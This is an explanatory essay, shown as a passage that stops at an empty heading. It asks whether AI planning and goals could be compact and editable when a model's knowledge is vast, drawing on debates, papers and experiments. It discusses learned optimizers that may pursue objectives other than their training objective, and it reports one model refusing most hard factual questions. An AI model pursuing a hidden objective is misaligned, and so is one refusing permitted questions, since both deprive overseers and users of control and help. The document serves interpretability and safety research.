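# Whether planning and goals can be compact in AI models whose knowledge is long-tailed

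## The argument and the claims inside it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers adjusted during training, rather than from instructions a person wrote. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, contain billions of these numbers, which together store an enormous amount of information about the world, including the birthplaces of minor composers and the plots of forgotten novels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. They hope this will make AI systems safer, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists scaling the methods to large models among the challenges.

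A network's knowledge is hard to explain partly because nobody can write a short account of millions of unrelated facts. Some researchers answer that safety may not require such an account, because the most important safety questions are whether a system plans, what it plans for and whether it deceives people. The mechanisms behind planning, goals and deception could be small even in a network whose knowledge is vast.

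### Basic terms

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change with every new sentence or chess position. To read activations, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to detect some property, such as whether a bishop stands on a given square. A probe that works shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers carry out an intervention, in which they change the activations or weights and check whether the network's behaviour changes as their explanation predicts.

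The description length of something is the number of bits in its shortest full description. For a function, the formal version (Kolmogorov complexity) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A million zeros have a tiny description length because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits.

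Rare facts, like the coin flips, are hard to compress. Suppose a list gives the birthplaces of a million people, and each could be any of a million towns with equal probability. Each entry then needs log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, bits, and the list needs about 20 million bits, whatever the encoding. Long-tailed knowledge likewise consists of a very large number of mostly rare facts that nobody can derive from one another. A mechanism inside a network is compact if its description is far shorter than that of the whole network.

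### The argument in steps

1. A large network holds long-tailed knowledge, so the network as a whole has no short description.
2. The network also does well on inputs that its training data did not contain. A bare store of past answers could not do that, so the network must also contain procedures with short descriptions.
3. An investigator can therefore set the stored facts aside as data and study the procedures that look them up and use them.
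4. In a varied environment, a procedure that searches for good plans takes fewer bits to specify than a list of good plans. Training favours solutions that take fewer bits, so planning should take the form of a compact search.
5. A search works better if it can break a problem into subproblems and run again on each of them. The same procedure then has to accept many different goals, which means that the goal is an input to the search and separate from it.
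6. Whoever finds that input can read the system's goal and replace it, without first explaining all the facts.

The steps about stored data come from *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), a public debate between Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on interpretability at the research organisation Apollo, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had just published a long critique of interpretability as a route to safety. Segerie observed that strong chess players memorise endgames, that a chess network might do the same, and that memorised material has no short description. Bushnaq agreed that some parts of a chess network, and of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, just store data. His example was the name of Tom Cruise's mother. But he thought those parts were the easy ones, because an investigator can factor them out, like a hard disk, before asking how the rest of the algorithm determines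 what to fetch and when.

Bushnaq expected the remainder to be simple because networks generalise. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. He said that a polynomial with that many coefficients, fitted to internet text, would fail on the first sentence outside that text, because it would in effect be a lookup table. GPT-3 does not fail that way, so the function it computes must be simpler than its parameter count suggests.

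He backed this up with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. A standard score for comparing statistical models, the Bayesian information criterion, can be written (up to a factor of two) as

n·L + (d/2)·log n

where n is the number of data points, L the average error on them and d the number of parameters. Lower is better, so an extra parameter worsens the score unless it improves the fit enough. The formula assumes that every setting of the parameters gives a different function. In neural networks, many settings give the same one. Singular learning theory drops the assumption and replaces d/2 with a smaller quantity. In the simplest case, where the best settings form a flat surface with m dimensions, the quantity is (d − m)/2. A line of equally good settings counts as one parameter fewer, a plane as two fewer.

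This is a good reason to expect a description shorter than the list of weights, but it doesn't establish how much shorter. A commenter on the debate remarked that a reduction from a trillion effective parameters to 100 million would still leave far too many for a person to understand. The calculation also covers the whole function, including facts, so it gives no separate figure for planning. Bushnaq himself called it a leap of faith that the short description would look like an algorithm someone could run step by step. He could name only one network that he thought researchers had probably reverse-engineered correctly, a small one that performs modular addition. Segerie pointed to the circuit GPT-2 uses to choose between "John" and "Mary" when completing a sentence. Its published description was already huge but still incomplete.

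### Why search might be the short description

The compression argument is older. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no such search, so it is not an optimizer. The question is when training will produce a network that is an optimizer.

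They illustrate this with a long maze, where the turn-by-turn route takes longer to describe than a general path-finding routine. To use invented numbers, a route with 10,000 two-way junctions takes up to 10,000 bits to write out, while a path-finding routine might fit into 3,000 bits and would solve every other maze too. A training process that strongly favoured short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it saw only one maze.

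Hubinger and colleagues also give a small model of why variety favours search. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training has a total of P bits of "optimization power" to spend. It can tune the network's behaviour for each situation directly, or it can build a search that contributes x bits in whatever situation arises, at a cost of f(x). The best choice of x maximises

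(P − f(x))/N + x

because direct tuning has to be shared out over all N situations and search does not. Take P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², again as invented numbers. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives 1,000 bits for each, and adding the best amount of search raises this only to 1,002.5. With 1,000 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives 10 bits for each, and putting everything into search gives 100.

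The same paper lists reasons why this might not happen in practice. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps, so it can reach a search routine only through intermediate networks that mostly keep improving, and a partial search routine may not help at all. Search also takes time to run. If training penalises running time, it will tend to produce networks that have useful heuristics (simple rules that give good answers in a limited range of cases) built in and do not search. Hubinger and colleagues expected many of the models that existed in 2019 to be networks of finely tuned heuristics rather than to search.

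In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (2022) defines general-purpose search as anything that takes in a goal from a wide class and returns a plan that achieves it. He thinks critics picture search too crudely, as listing whole plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead looks first for a free slot in the calendar, because time is scarce, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be. A program looking for a road route from Los Angeles to Seattle looks for routes to San Francisco or Sacramento on the way, which means running the same search with a different destination. Wentworth therefore expects search to be retargetable, meaning that it can pursue a different goal without any other change. In his version of the compression argument, a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free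 to vary, so it fills a larger share of the possible parameter settings and training is more likely to find it.

Ivan Vendrov disputed that last part in the comments on Wentworth's essay. He wrote that training commonly favours small weights, and that a network with small weights need not have a short description. He also argued that if networks were so compressible, engineers should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they had managed a factor of about two before performance fell sharply. Bushnaq replied that he had some mathematics suggesting that the two kinds of simplicity are related. He added that a network with half its directions free is already a lot simpler than it looks, and that the free directions need not line up with individual weights that an engineer could delete. Vendrov's figure is old, and much smaller models have since matched GPT-3 on many tasks. Those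 models used different training data and methods, though, so their performance doesn't show how far GPT-3 itself could shrink. Vendrov said the rest of the essay had made him substantially more inclined to expect search inside trained networks.

### Retargeting the search

If a network did contain a retargetable search, developers could try to aim it at a target they chose. Wentworth had proposed this shortly before in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Developers would find the network's internal concept for the target, such as the user's intention, then find the search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. The proposal also assumes that networks form concepts close enough to human ones for the target to exist inside them, an assumption Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis.

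The method is attractive because it would remove what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, the risk that a network ends up pursuing a different objective from the one it was trained on. Wentworth says plainly that developers would still have to choose a good objective (outer alignment), and he would not want to try the method on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects that developers would have to spell out the target in the network's own concepts, instead of finding it ready-made, and repeat the retargeting during training while the search was still forming.

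### Four claims

The argument combines four claims, and any of them could fail while others hold.

One claim in the argument is that planning has a short description. Planning could instead be a bag of heuristics, many simple rules added together with no short algorithm underlying them.

Another claim is that planning is localised in parts of the network that researchers can find and change without changing much else. A short description does not guarantee this. If a compiler copies a ten-line function into a thousand places in a program, the function is still short, but changing it in the compiled program means changing every copy. Conversely, the photographs on a hard disk are all in one place but have no short description.

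Another claim is that researchers can read and change the goal. This requires a goal representation, an internal state that determines which outcomes the planning aims at. Some planners have no separate goal representation. They are like a building with a sign in every room pointing the way to the exit. People can follow the signs out, but no single sign shows where the exit is, and moving the exit would mean repainting most of the signs.

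The remaining claim is that finding the planner and its goal would be enough to judge whether the system is safe. This is true only if nothing elsewhere in the network can produce dangerous behaviour. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay that argues for fully reverse-engineering networks, pointed out that a perfect answer to any question about a network requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Segerie thought it plausible that models have no clear single goal, and even Bushnaq doubted that they contain a separate component for lying.

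### A chess program with its knowledge on disk

Conventional chess programs show what a clean division would look like. Crafty, for example, was written by hand and has no neural network. Its main search routine fills a single file, *search.c*, which has 903 lines (41,556 bytes) in Debian's copy, including long comments. The routine tries a move, calls itself on the resulting position with less depth remaining, and keeps the best result. Other files generate moves and score positions, and the whole package has about 36,000 lines of code. A chess program can be far smaller. Sunfish, written in Python, has 131 lines, excluding comments and blank lines, and is rated above 2000 on the website Lichess.

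Endgame tables, by contrast, list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left on the board. The complete tables for seven pieces cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions and take up 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (2018). That is about 0.35 bits per position, but the tables are still more than 400 million times the size of Crafty's search file. For eight pieces, only a partial set is available. Lichess' *Op1* (2026) describes tables of 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes) that cover 1.3% of the legal positions. At the same rate, the full set would need more than five petabytes, and Lichess does not expect it soon.

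About 25 lines of code connect Crafty's search to its tables. If six or fewer pieces remain and a few other conditions hold, the search looks up the position and returns the stored result. A programmer can leave those lines out with one compiler setting, and the program still plays chess. In Bushnaq's terms, the tables are the hard disk, and someone could learn how Crafty plans without reading any of their entries.

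So a capable system can keep planning separate from a huge body of stored knowledge. But Crafty gives no evidence about whether training keeps them separate. Its programmers put the search in its own file for their own convenience, a reason that doesn't apply to gradient descent.

The comparison is also imperfect because endgame tables follow entirely from the rules of chess. Lichess explains that programs generate them backwards from checkmate or known wins. Strictly speaking, their description length is therefore small, since it includes only the rules and the generating program. No amount of computation could regenerate the name of an actor's mother in this way. Storing the tables does save time. Generating the seven-piece set took five months, according to revoof, on machines that included one with 384 threads and over a terabyte of memory. The tables therefore still illustrate the trade-off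 that Hubinger and colleagues describe, in which a system that has to answer quickly does better with answers worked out beforehand.

### Goal-specific heuristics

Crafty's search file also illustrates the main difficulty with retargeting. Near the end of a line of play, the routine in Debian's copy skips some moves if the player's material (the total value of the pieces) plus a margin is no better than a result already secured. This saves a lot of time, but it makes sense only if the aim is to win ordinary chess.

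A commenter on Wentworth's proposal made the same point with the chess program Stockfish. Suppose someone changed its goal to maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has. Its search would still run, but its heuristics for estimating winning chances would no longer help, and its endgame tables would be useless until someone recomputed them. Good heuristics often multiply the speed of a search, so a retargeted system might be far too slow to compete with one trained for the new goal from the start.

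Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the general objection in the same discussion. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work lies in whatever proposed them, and changing the final criterion leaves the proposals as they were. He discussed A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, which ranks each point n by

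g(n) + h(n)

where g is the cost of getting to n and h a heuristic estimate of the cost that remains. If a system has only ever had one goal, Shah asked, why would gradient descent not fill h with shortcuts specific to that goal?

Wentworth answered that many heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. One general way to produce them is to ignore some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier problem that is left. In a maze, for example, the shortest route would be a straight line if there were no walls, so straight-line distance can serve as a heuristic for any start and finish. In his essay on search, he adds that someone with a crowded calendar should look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday, because their time is scarce whatever the plan.

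This is a good answer for heuristics like straight-line distance, which takes the destination as an input. Crafty's material rule has no such input, and the aim of winning is built into it. Wentworth's reasoning suggests that networks trained on many different tasks should contain many reusable heuristics, but it gives much less reason to expect them in a network trained on one game with one way to win.

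Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full understanding of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it basically possible, though the result would be quite unlike a normal person. His evidence was that people can take on almost arbitrary tasks. One of his colleagues had, among other things, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. Wentworth conceded that most people mostly act from habit and make little use of this ability. The colleague's record shows that people can search for plans on request, but it is weaker evidence that an outsider could set a person's final goal, because the colleague had his own reasons for taking on each task.

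Shah and Wentworth turned out to be imagining different systems. Shah had in mind a network that is entirely a search with one built-in objective, while Wentworth had in mind one that repeatedly calls a search routine with changing subgoals. Shah asked what developers would overwrite in Wentworth's kind of network. Wentworth replied that they would overwrite only the outermost call, so the search could still set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but he still expected real systems to depend mostly on heuristics tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

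Another commenter on the proposal suggested that developers would gain a lot even if Shah was right about the heuristics. If they could read the goal but not replace it, they could change the training setup, retrain, and check the new goal before deploying the system.

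## Facts and reasoning in language models, measured separately

Crafty's programmers kept its search code separate from its endgame tables. A language model learns facts and skills together from the same text, and nobody specifies where the model stores either. The argument for compact planning assumes that the facts still take up far more space than the procedures that use them.

Researchers have tested this assumption by asking models of many sizes about obscure facts, by training a very small model on competition problems, and by removing memorised text from a network to see which abilities survive. None of this work measures planning or goals. A model could solve mathematics problems with few parameters and still choose its actions using a collection of separate heuristics, so even clear results would support only the argument's premise.

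### How much a parameter can hold

It is hard to count the facts a model has stored about real people, because it can sometimes guess them. For example, a Japanese name makes a birthplace in Japan likely. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) avoided this problem by inventing up to 20 million people and choosing their birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects, employers and places of work at random. They wrote these details into short biographies and trained language models only on those. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it could have stored, then divided that number by the model's parameter count.

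Models of many depths and widths stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. Rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce the 2-bit capacity, so the models used roughly a quarter of the space that 8-bit weights provide. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

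*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports another estimate, about 3.6 bits, from models trained on random sequences. Researchers therefore often give a range of 2 to 4 bits.

A simple sum shows what this means for rare facts. Suppose an institution could have opened in any year from about 1500 to 2025. That leaves some 500 possibilities, or about 9 bits for each founding year. A billion of them take 9 billion bits, and at 2 bits per parameter a model needs

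9,000,000,000 / 2 = 4.5 billion parameters

to hold them. At 3.6 bits it needs 2.5 billion, and at the 1 bit that Allen-Zhu and Li found for less familiar facts it needs 9 billion. The sum leaves out the names of the institutions. It also treats all years as equally likely, when in reality some periods produced far more institutions than others, so a clever encoding could save a little.

Basareh and colleagues think such estimates underestimate the transformer, the type of network behind language models. They trained very small, one-layer transformers on sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts such as "Paris, capital of, France". For each set, they looked for the narrowest network that could learn every fact, where the width d is how many numbers the network uses to represent each word. They tuned the training settings much more carefully than earlier researchers had, and allowed up to 40,000 presentations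 of each fact. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts N. A one-layer network has 12d² + 15d parameters outside its table of words, so the number of those parameters grows only with the square of log N.

The table of words is where the catch lies. It holds d numbers for every word or name, and in these experiments the number of names grew along with the number of facts. A counting argument shows that something had to grow. If each of N random facts has V possible answers, there are V^N possible sets of facts. A network with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. To be able to store any of the sets, it needs

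P ≥ N · log₂(V) / b

whatever the training method. Since the rest of the network grows so slowly, most of the information must end up in the table once N is large.

In these tiny models, the store of facts grows while the machinery that reads it hardly does, which is close to Bushnaq's picture of a hard disk. A large language model cannot separate the two in quite this way, because it recalls far more facts than it has entries in its vocabulary and so must store many of them in other weights. Basareh and colleagues also found that networks could hold more facts when some facts followed from others, for instance because a relation was symmetric.

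### Rare facts and model size

If rare facts cannot be compressed, a model's size should limit how many it can recall, and better training methods should eventually stop raising that number. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested this on many real models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026. The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of rarity. One of the easiest questions asks for the capital of Portugal, and one from the middle of the range asks for the year National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Many of the hardest name a little-known computer scientist and ask for that person's field and one piece of their work.

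Six reference models set the tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion does not. The last tier contains questions that all six got wrong.

Li then compared 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, so that anyone can see how large they are. They ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size:

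accuracy ≈ 0.159 · log₁₀(parameters) + constant

On the fitted line, a model with ten times as many parameters had about 16 percentage points higher accuracy. The line accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models (R² = 0.910).

Scores probably rise with the logarithm of model size, even though storage per parameter is fixed, because the test gives every tier the same weight while the world contains far more rare facts than common ones. Each of the seven tiers is worth about 14 points. A model with ten times the capacity may store many times more facts but gain only slightly more than one tier's worth of points.

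Some of the good fit comes from how Li built the test. Li used models of different sizes to decide which questions counted as hard, and dropped the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. Both choices favour a smooth relation with size. But the relation extends beyond the reference models. When Li left out each of the 93 models in turn and predicted its size from the others, half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48.

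Li estimated how accuracy on rare facts changed over time among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. For models of the same size, the estimated change was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier estimate, called the densing law, is that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that had applied to rare facts, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month, or roughly 40 points over the period.

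Models of a given size improved quickly on tests that require reasoning. Li found that scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 0.8 points a month on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam. On SimpleQA, which asks for plain facts, scores rose by only 0.03 points a month, although Li had results for just ten models. This contrast is good evidence that developers haven't learned to pack rare facts more tightly into a network.

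The flat line is weaker evidence that rare facts have reached a limit. Developers compete on reasoning tests and gain little from a model that knows when obscure museums were founded, so the line may partly reflect what they chose to train for. A developer who cared about rare facts could probably fit more of them into a model of the same size, at least until it reached the limit set by the counting argument. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of the useful text cut the loss to a factor of 2.

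Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reproduced the first version of Li's study in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found serious faults. Li had used the fitted line to estimate the sizes of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. The code raised negative scores in a tier to zero, although Li's paper said it did not. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, but there are other Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. After correcting for both problems, Benjamin and Lawrence estimated about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, but they did not trust that number either.

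Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The figures above come from the revised version, which has simpler scoring, leaves out 89 flawed questions and gives wide ranges for closed models. The result about time was much more robust. Benjamin and Lawrence allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out the open-weight reference models and changed the scoring, and the monthly change always stayed within 0.4 points of zero.

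The test counts a refusal as ignorance, so it can underestimate what a model knows. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, against 73% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older model. If newer open-weight models also refuse more often, their scores may understate any improvement in what they store.

Li also checked whether reasoning could make up for missing facts. Across 30 pairs of models, the version that wrote out its reasoning before answering scored 2.3 points higher on average, but the benefit disappeared on the rarest questions. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact stored in its weights, but not reconstruct one that training never stored, such as a founding year.

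Li's data are less informative about where the facts are. Some of the models use a mixture of experts, which means that only part of the network works on any given word. Their total parameter count predicted accuracy better (R² = 0.67) than the number of parameters in use at one time (0.41), which fits the idea that facts are spread over all the experts. But Benjamin and Lawrence point out that the number in use varies little between these models, which lowers its R². When they compared typical errors in predicting a model's size, the difference was much smaller, a factor of 1.49 against 1.69.

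### A small model that solves hard problems

A general procedure, like the path-finding routine for mazes, doesn't have to grow with the number of cases it handles. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) illustrates this with a simplified network that has to apply two operations in turn to an item. If there are M operations and d numbers represent each item, looking up the result for every pair of operations takes M²d² parameters, while applying a general rule takes 2d². With 20 operations and d = 64, that is about 1.6 million parameters for the look-up table and about 8,000 for the rule. Doubling the number of operations makes the table four times as large but doesn't change the size of the rule.

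Real reasoning is much messier, so the question is how few parameters it needs in practice. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, took a small model for writing code, with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on worked solutions in mathematics, programming and science. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded attempts that led to correct answers. Their report, published in June 2026 by the Chinese company Sina Weibo, compares the result with much larger models:

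| Model | Parameters | AIME26 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

AIME26 is the 2026 edition of a math competition for strong American high-school students. OJBench is a set of programming-contest problems, graded by running the submitted code. VibeThinker-3B scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's leading models at the time, on AIME26 but far lower on GPQA-Diamond.

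Xu and colleagues explain this with their "Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis". Reasoning about problems with checkable answers consists of searching, respecting constraints, correcting errors and combining steps, and they think a small, reusable core can do all this. Knowledge has no such core, because it consists of a huge number of separate facts and concepts, which take many parameters to cover. This hypothesis is nearly the premise of the argument for compact planning. The AIME26 result is impressive support for the half about reasoning, since few people would have expected a 3-billion-parameter model to reach that level a couple of years earlier.

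However, the scores do not divide as neatly as the hypothesis suggests. VibeThinker-3B trails Gemini 3 Pro by 20 points on OJBench, where answers are checkable and should require little encyclopedic knowledge. That is almost as large as its 22-point deficit on GPQA-Diamond. AIME26 is the only one of the report's five mathematics tests on which VibeThinker-3B beats Gemini 3 Pro with a single attempt per problem, and the margin is worth less than one problem. VibeThinker-3B does better when it makes 32 attempts, checks the main claims in each and combines the answers, but this takes far more computation.

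GPQA-Diamond, too, tests more than knowledge, since Li found that scores at a fixed model size rose by 2 points a month. Qwen3.5-4B, only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, scores 6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond but lower on AIME26 and OJBench. So at least some of VibeThinker-3B's deficit must come from its training or from the code-specialised model it started from, rather than from having too few parameters.

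Another complication is that VibeThinker-3B learned its methods partly from other models. Xu and colleagues had stronger "teacher" models write several solutions to each problem, kept the ones that passed their checks and trained the small model on them. This hardly affects a claim about description length, because a 3-billion-parameter model that solves these problems proves that 3 billion parameters are enough, wherever its methods came from. It matters more for a claim about what training finds. According to the compression argument, ordinary training will arrive at compact procedures because they are compact, and a procedure copied from a larger model's written solutions is poor evidence for that.

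Three billion parameters are also a lot for anyone who wants to read them. At 16 bits each they fill 6 gigabytes, more than 140,000 times the size of Crafty's search file, and the commenter on Bushnaq's debate with Segerie considered even 100 million too many. The part of the network that reasons could be far smaller, since the network also holds facts, grammar and programming knowledge, but VibeThinker-3B doesn't show how much smaller. The model also writes out long chains of reasoning as it works, so much of the organisation may be in that text rather than in the parameters.

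The hope for small reasoners is older than VibeThinker-3B. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised the name "cognitive core" for a model with a few billion parameters that sacrifices as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for ability and looks up the facts it needs. *A Technique of Pure Reason*, an essay that proposed nearly the same thing a few weeks earlier, says that the main obstacle is training. According to the essay, every sentence a model learns from slightly improves its thinking but also encourages it to memorise, and developers do not know how to get the improvement without the memorisation. The essay adds that people could see which facts a model was using if it had to look everything up.

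The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, likes the idea but doubts that it will work. People learn a method of reasoning from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after a lot of practice. The same could be true of models, and their reasoning might still depend on the examples they learned from. If so, removing the examples would remove the method too. Goedecke also suspects that good reasoning requires broad concepts, such as "animal" in addition to "dog", and that small models have less room for them.

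VibeThinker-3B is evidence against the more general worry that small models cannot reason well. It does not settle the worry about examples, because Xu and colleagues trained the model on a huge number of examples and did not test how many it had retained.

### Removing memorised text from a network

If Goedecke is right, removing memorised material from a model should damage its reasoning. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), including Bushnaq, ran roughly this experiment at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and reported it in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They used OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose public training data let them search for passages it had memorised. They gave it 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from a training document and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 48 exactly.

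To find the weights behind this recitation, they looked at the curvature of the loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A direction is a combination of small changes to many weights. If a change of size t in some direction raises the loss by roughly ½·c·t², then c is the curvature in that direction. When the curvature is high, even a small change makes the model's predictions noticeably worse.

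Earlier researchers had linked memorisation to high curvature, because a slight change to the right weights can spoil exact recall of a passage. Merullo and colleagues realised that averaging over many texts would reverse this. In an invented example with 1,000 texts, one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised passage and zero for every other text, so its average is 0.1. A second direction, used for a general skill, has a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average is 1. The general direction has ten times the average curvature, even though the memorised passage is much more sensitive to its own direction than any text is to the general one.

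A full table of curvatures for 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats one weight matrix W at a time:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each matrix they recorded the incoming activations a and the gradients g, which measure how strongly the loss responds to each of the matrix's outputs.
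2. They averaged the products of these numbers to get two tables, A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ. A describes which input patterns are common, and G describes which output patterns affect the loss.
3. They broke A down into separate input patterns vⱼ with strengths μⱼ, and G into output patterns uᵢ with strengths λᵢ (the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the two tables). Each pairing gives a component uᵢvⱼᵀ, which turns one input pattern into one output pattern. Its average curvature is approximately λᵢ·μⱼ.
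4. They rewrote W as a weighted sum of all these components and ranked them by average curvature.
5. They kept the highest-ranked components until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

They applied the last step only in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers. Within each layer they changed two of the three matrices in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and which many researchers associate with stored facts. They then compared the edited model with the original on a range of tasks:

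| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions (the prompt contains the answer) | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions (the answer must come from the weights) | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model recited 3.4% of the training passages word for word, down from 99.9%. It completed 16.1% of a separate set of famous historical quotations, which Merullo and colleagues had not used to choose the settings. An older method, which needs a list of passages to remove, did about as well on the training passages, but the model could still complete 60% of the quotations. So the low-ranked components support memorisation in general, not just of one collection of texts.

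The same edit gave an even clearer result in an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues had trained it with random labels on a tenth of the pictures, which it could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced fell from 82% to 3.5%. It now gave the correct label for two-thirds of those pictures, even though it had been trained only on wrong labels for them. Its accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 67% to about 72%. The network must have had the general ability to recognise objects before the edit, with the memorised exceptions overriding it.

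The language model lost mostly rare facts. Its accuracy barely changed on very common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on who runs which company. This fits how the method works, because a component used for a frequently mentioned fact helps with many texts and so has a higher average curvature.

These results count against the strongest version of Goedecke's doubt. The edited model lost nearly all of its ability to recite memorized passages and kept its logical reasoning, so that reasoning did not depend on being able to reproduce particular passages. But the model also kept around 80% of its performance on closed-book questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would reason with most of its facts gone.

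The edit did not isolate a small reasoning core either. Merullo and colleagues did not change the other 29 layers or the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, and the reasoning might depend mostly on those. They had to try many combinations of layers to find one that worked well, and they think memorisation is probably widely distributed. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

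The damage to arithmetic is the surprising result in the table, since arithmetic seems much more like logic than trivia. The damage was quite specific. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

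One explanation is that the model had memorised its sums. There are only 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, and each answer takes less than 8 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, about 30,000 of the model's 7 billion parameters could hold them all. Another explanation is that the model does calculate, but with weights it uses for hardly anything else. Most text contains no sums, so those weights would have a low average curvature even if they carried out a simple algorithm. Arithmetic may also be easier to break, because a small disturbance makes a calculated number wrong but often leaves a true-or-false judgement unchanged.

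Merullo and colleagues say that their results do not distinguish between memorised patterns and precise machinery, and they cite earlier research supporting each explanation. Under either one, the method is of limited use for finding a compact planner. Average curvature depends on how many texts the model uses a component for and how much it needs the component there, not on how long a description the component requires. By this measure, a planning procedure that a model used on one text in a thousand would look much like a memorised passage, however short the procedure was.

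## Othello: many rules where a short algorithm exists

The arithmetic results left it unclear whether the model calculates its sums or has memorised them. Such questions are easier to settle with a board game, because researchers know a correct procedure and can check whether the network follows it.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour. A program can find the legal moves with a few lines of code. From each empty square, it steps outwards in each of the eight directions, over one or more opposing discs, and checks whether one of the player's own discs comes next. The same steps identify the discs that a move flips.

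Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It learned to predict legal moves from 20 million games of random legal play, written as lists of squares, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, yet the network's top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves.

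Othello-GPT can show whether training finds a short algorithm when one exists. Its task doesn't require planning, because the model isn't trained to win.

### The board inside the network

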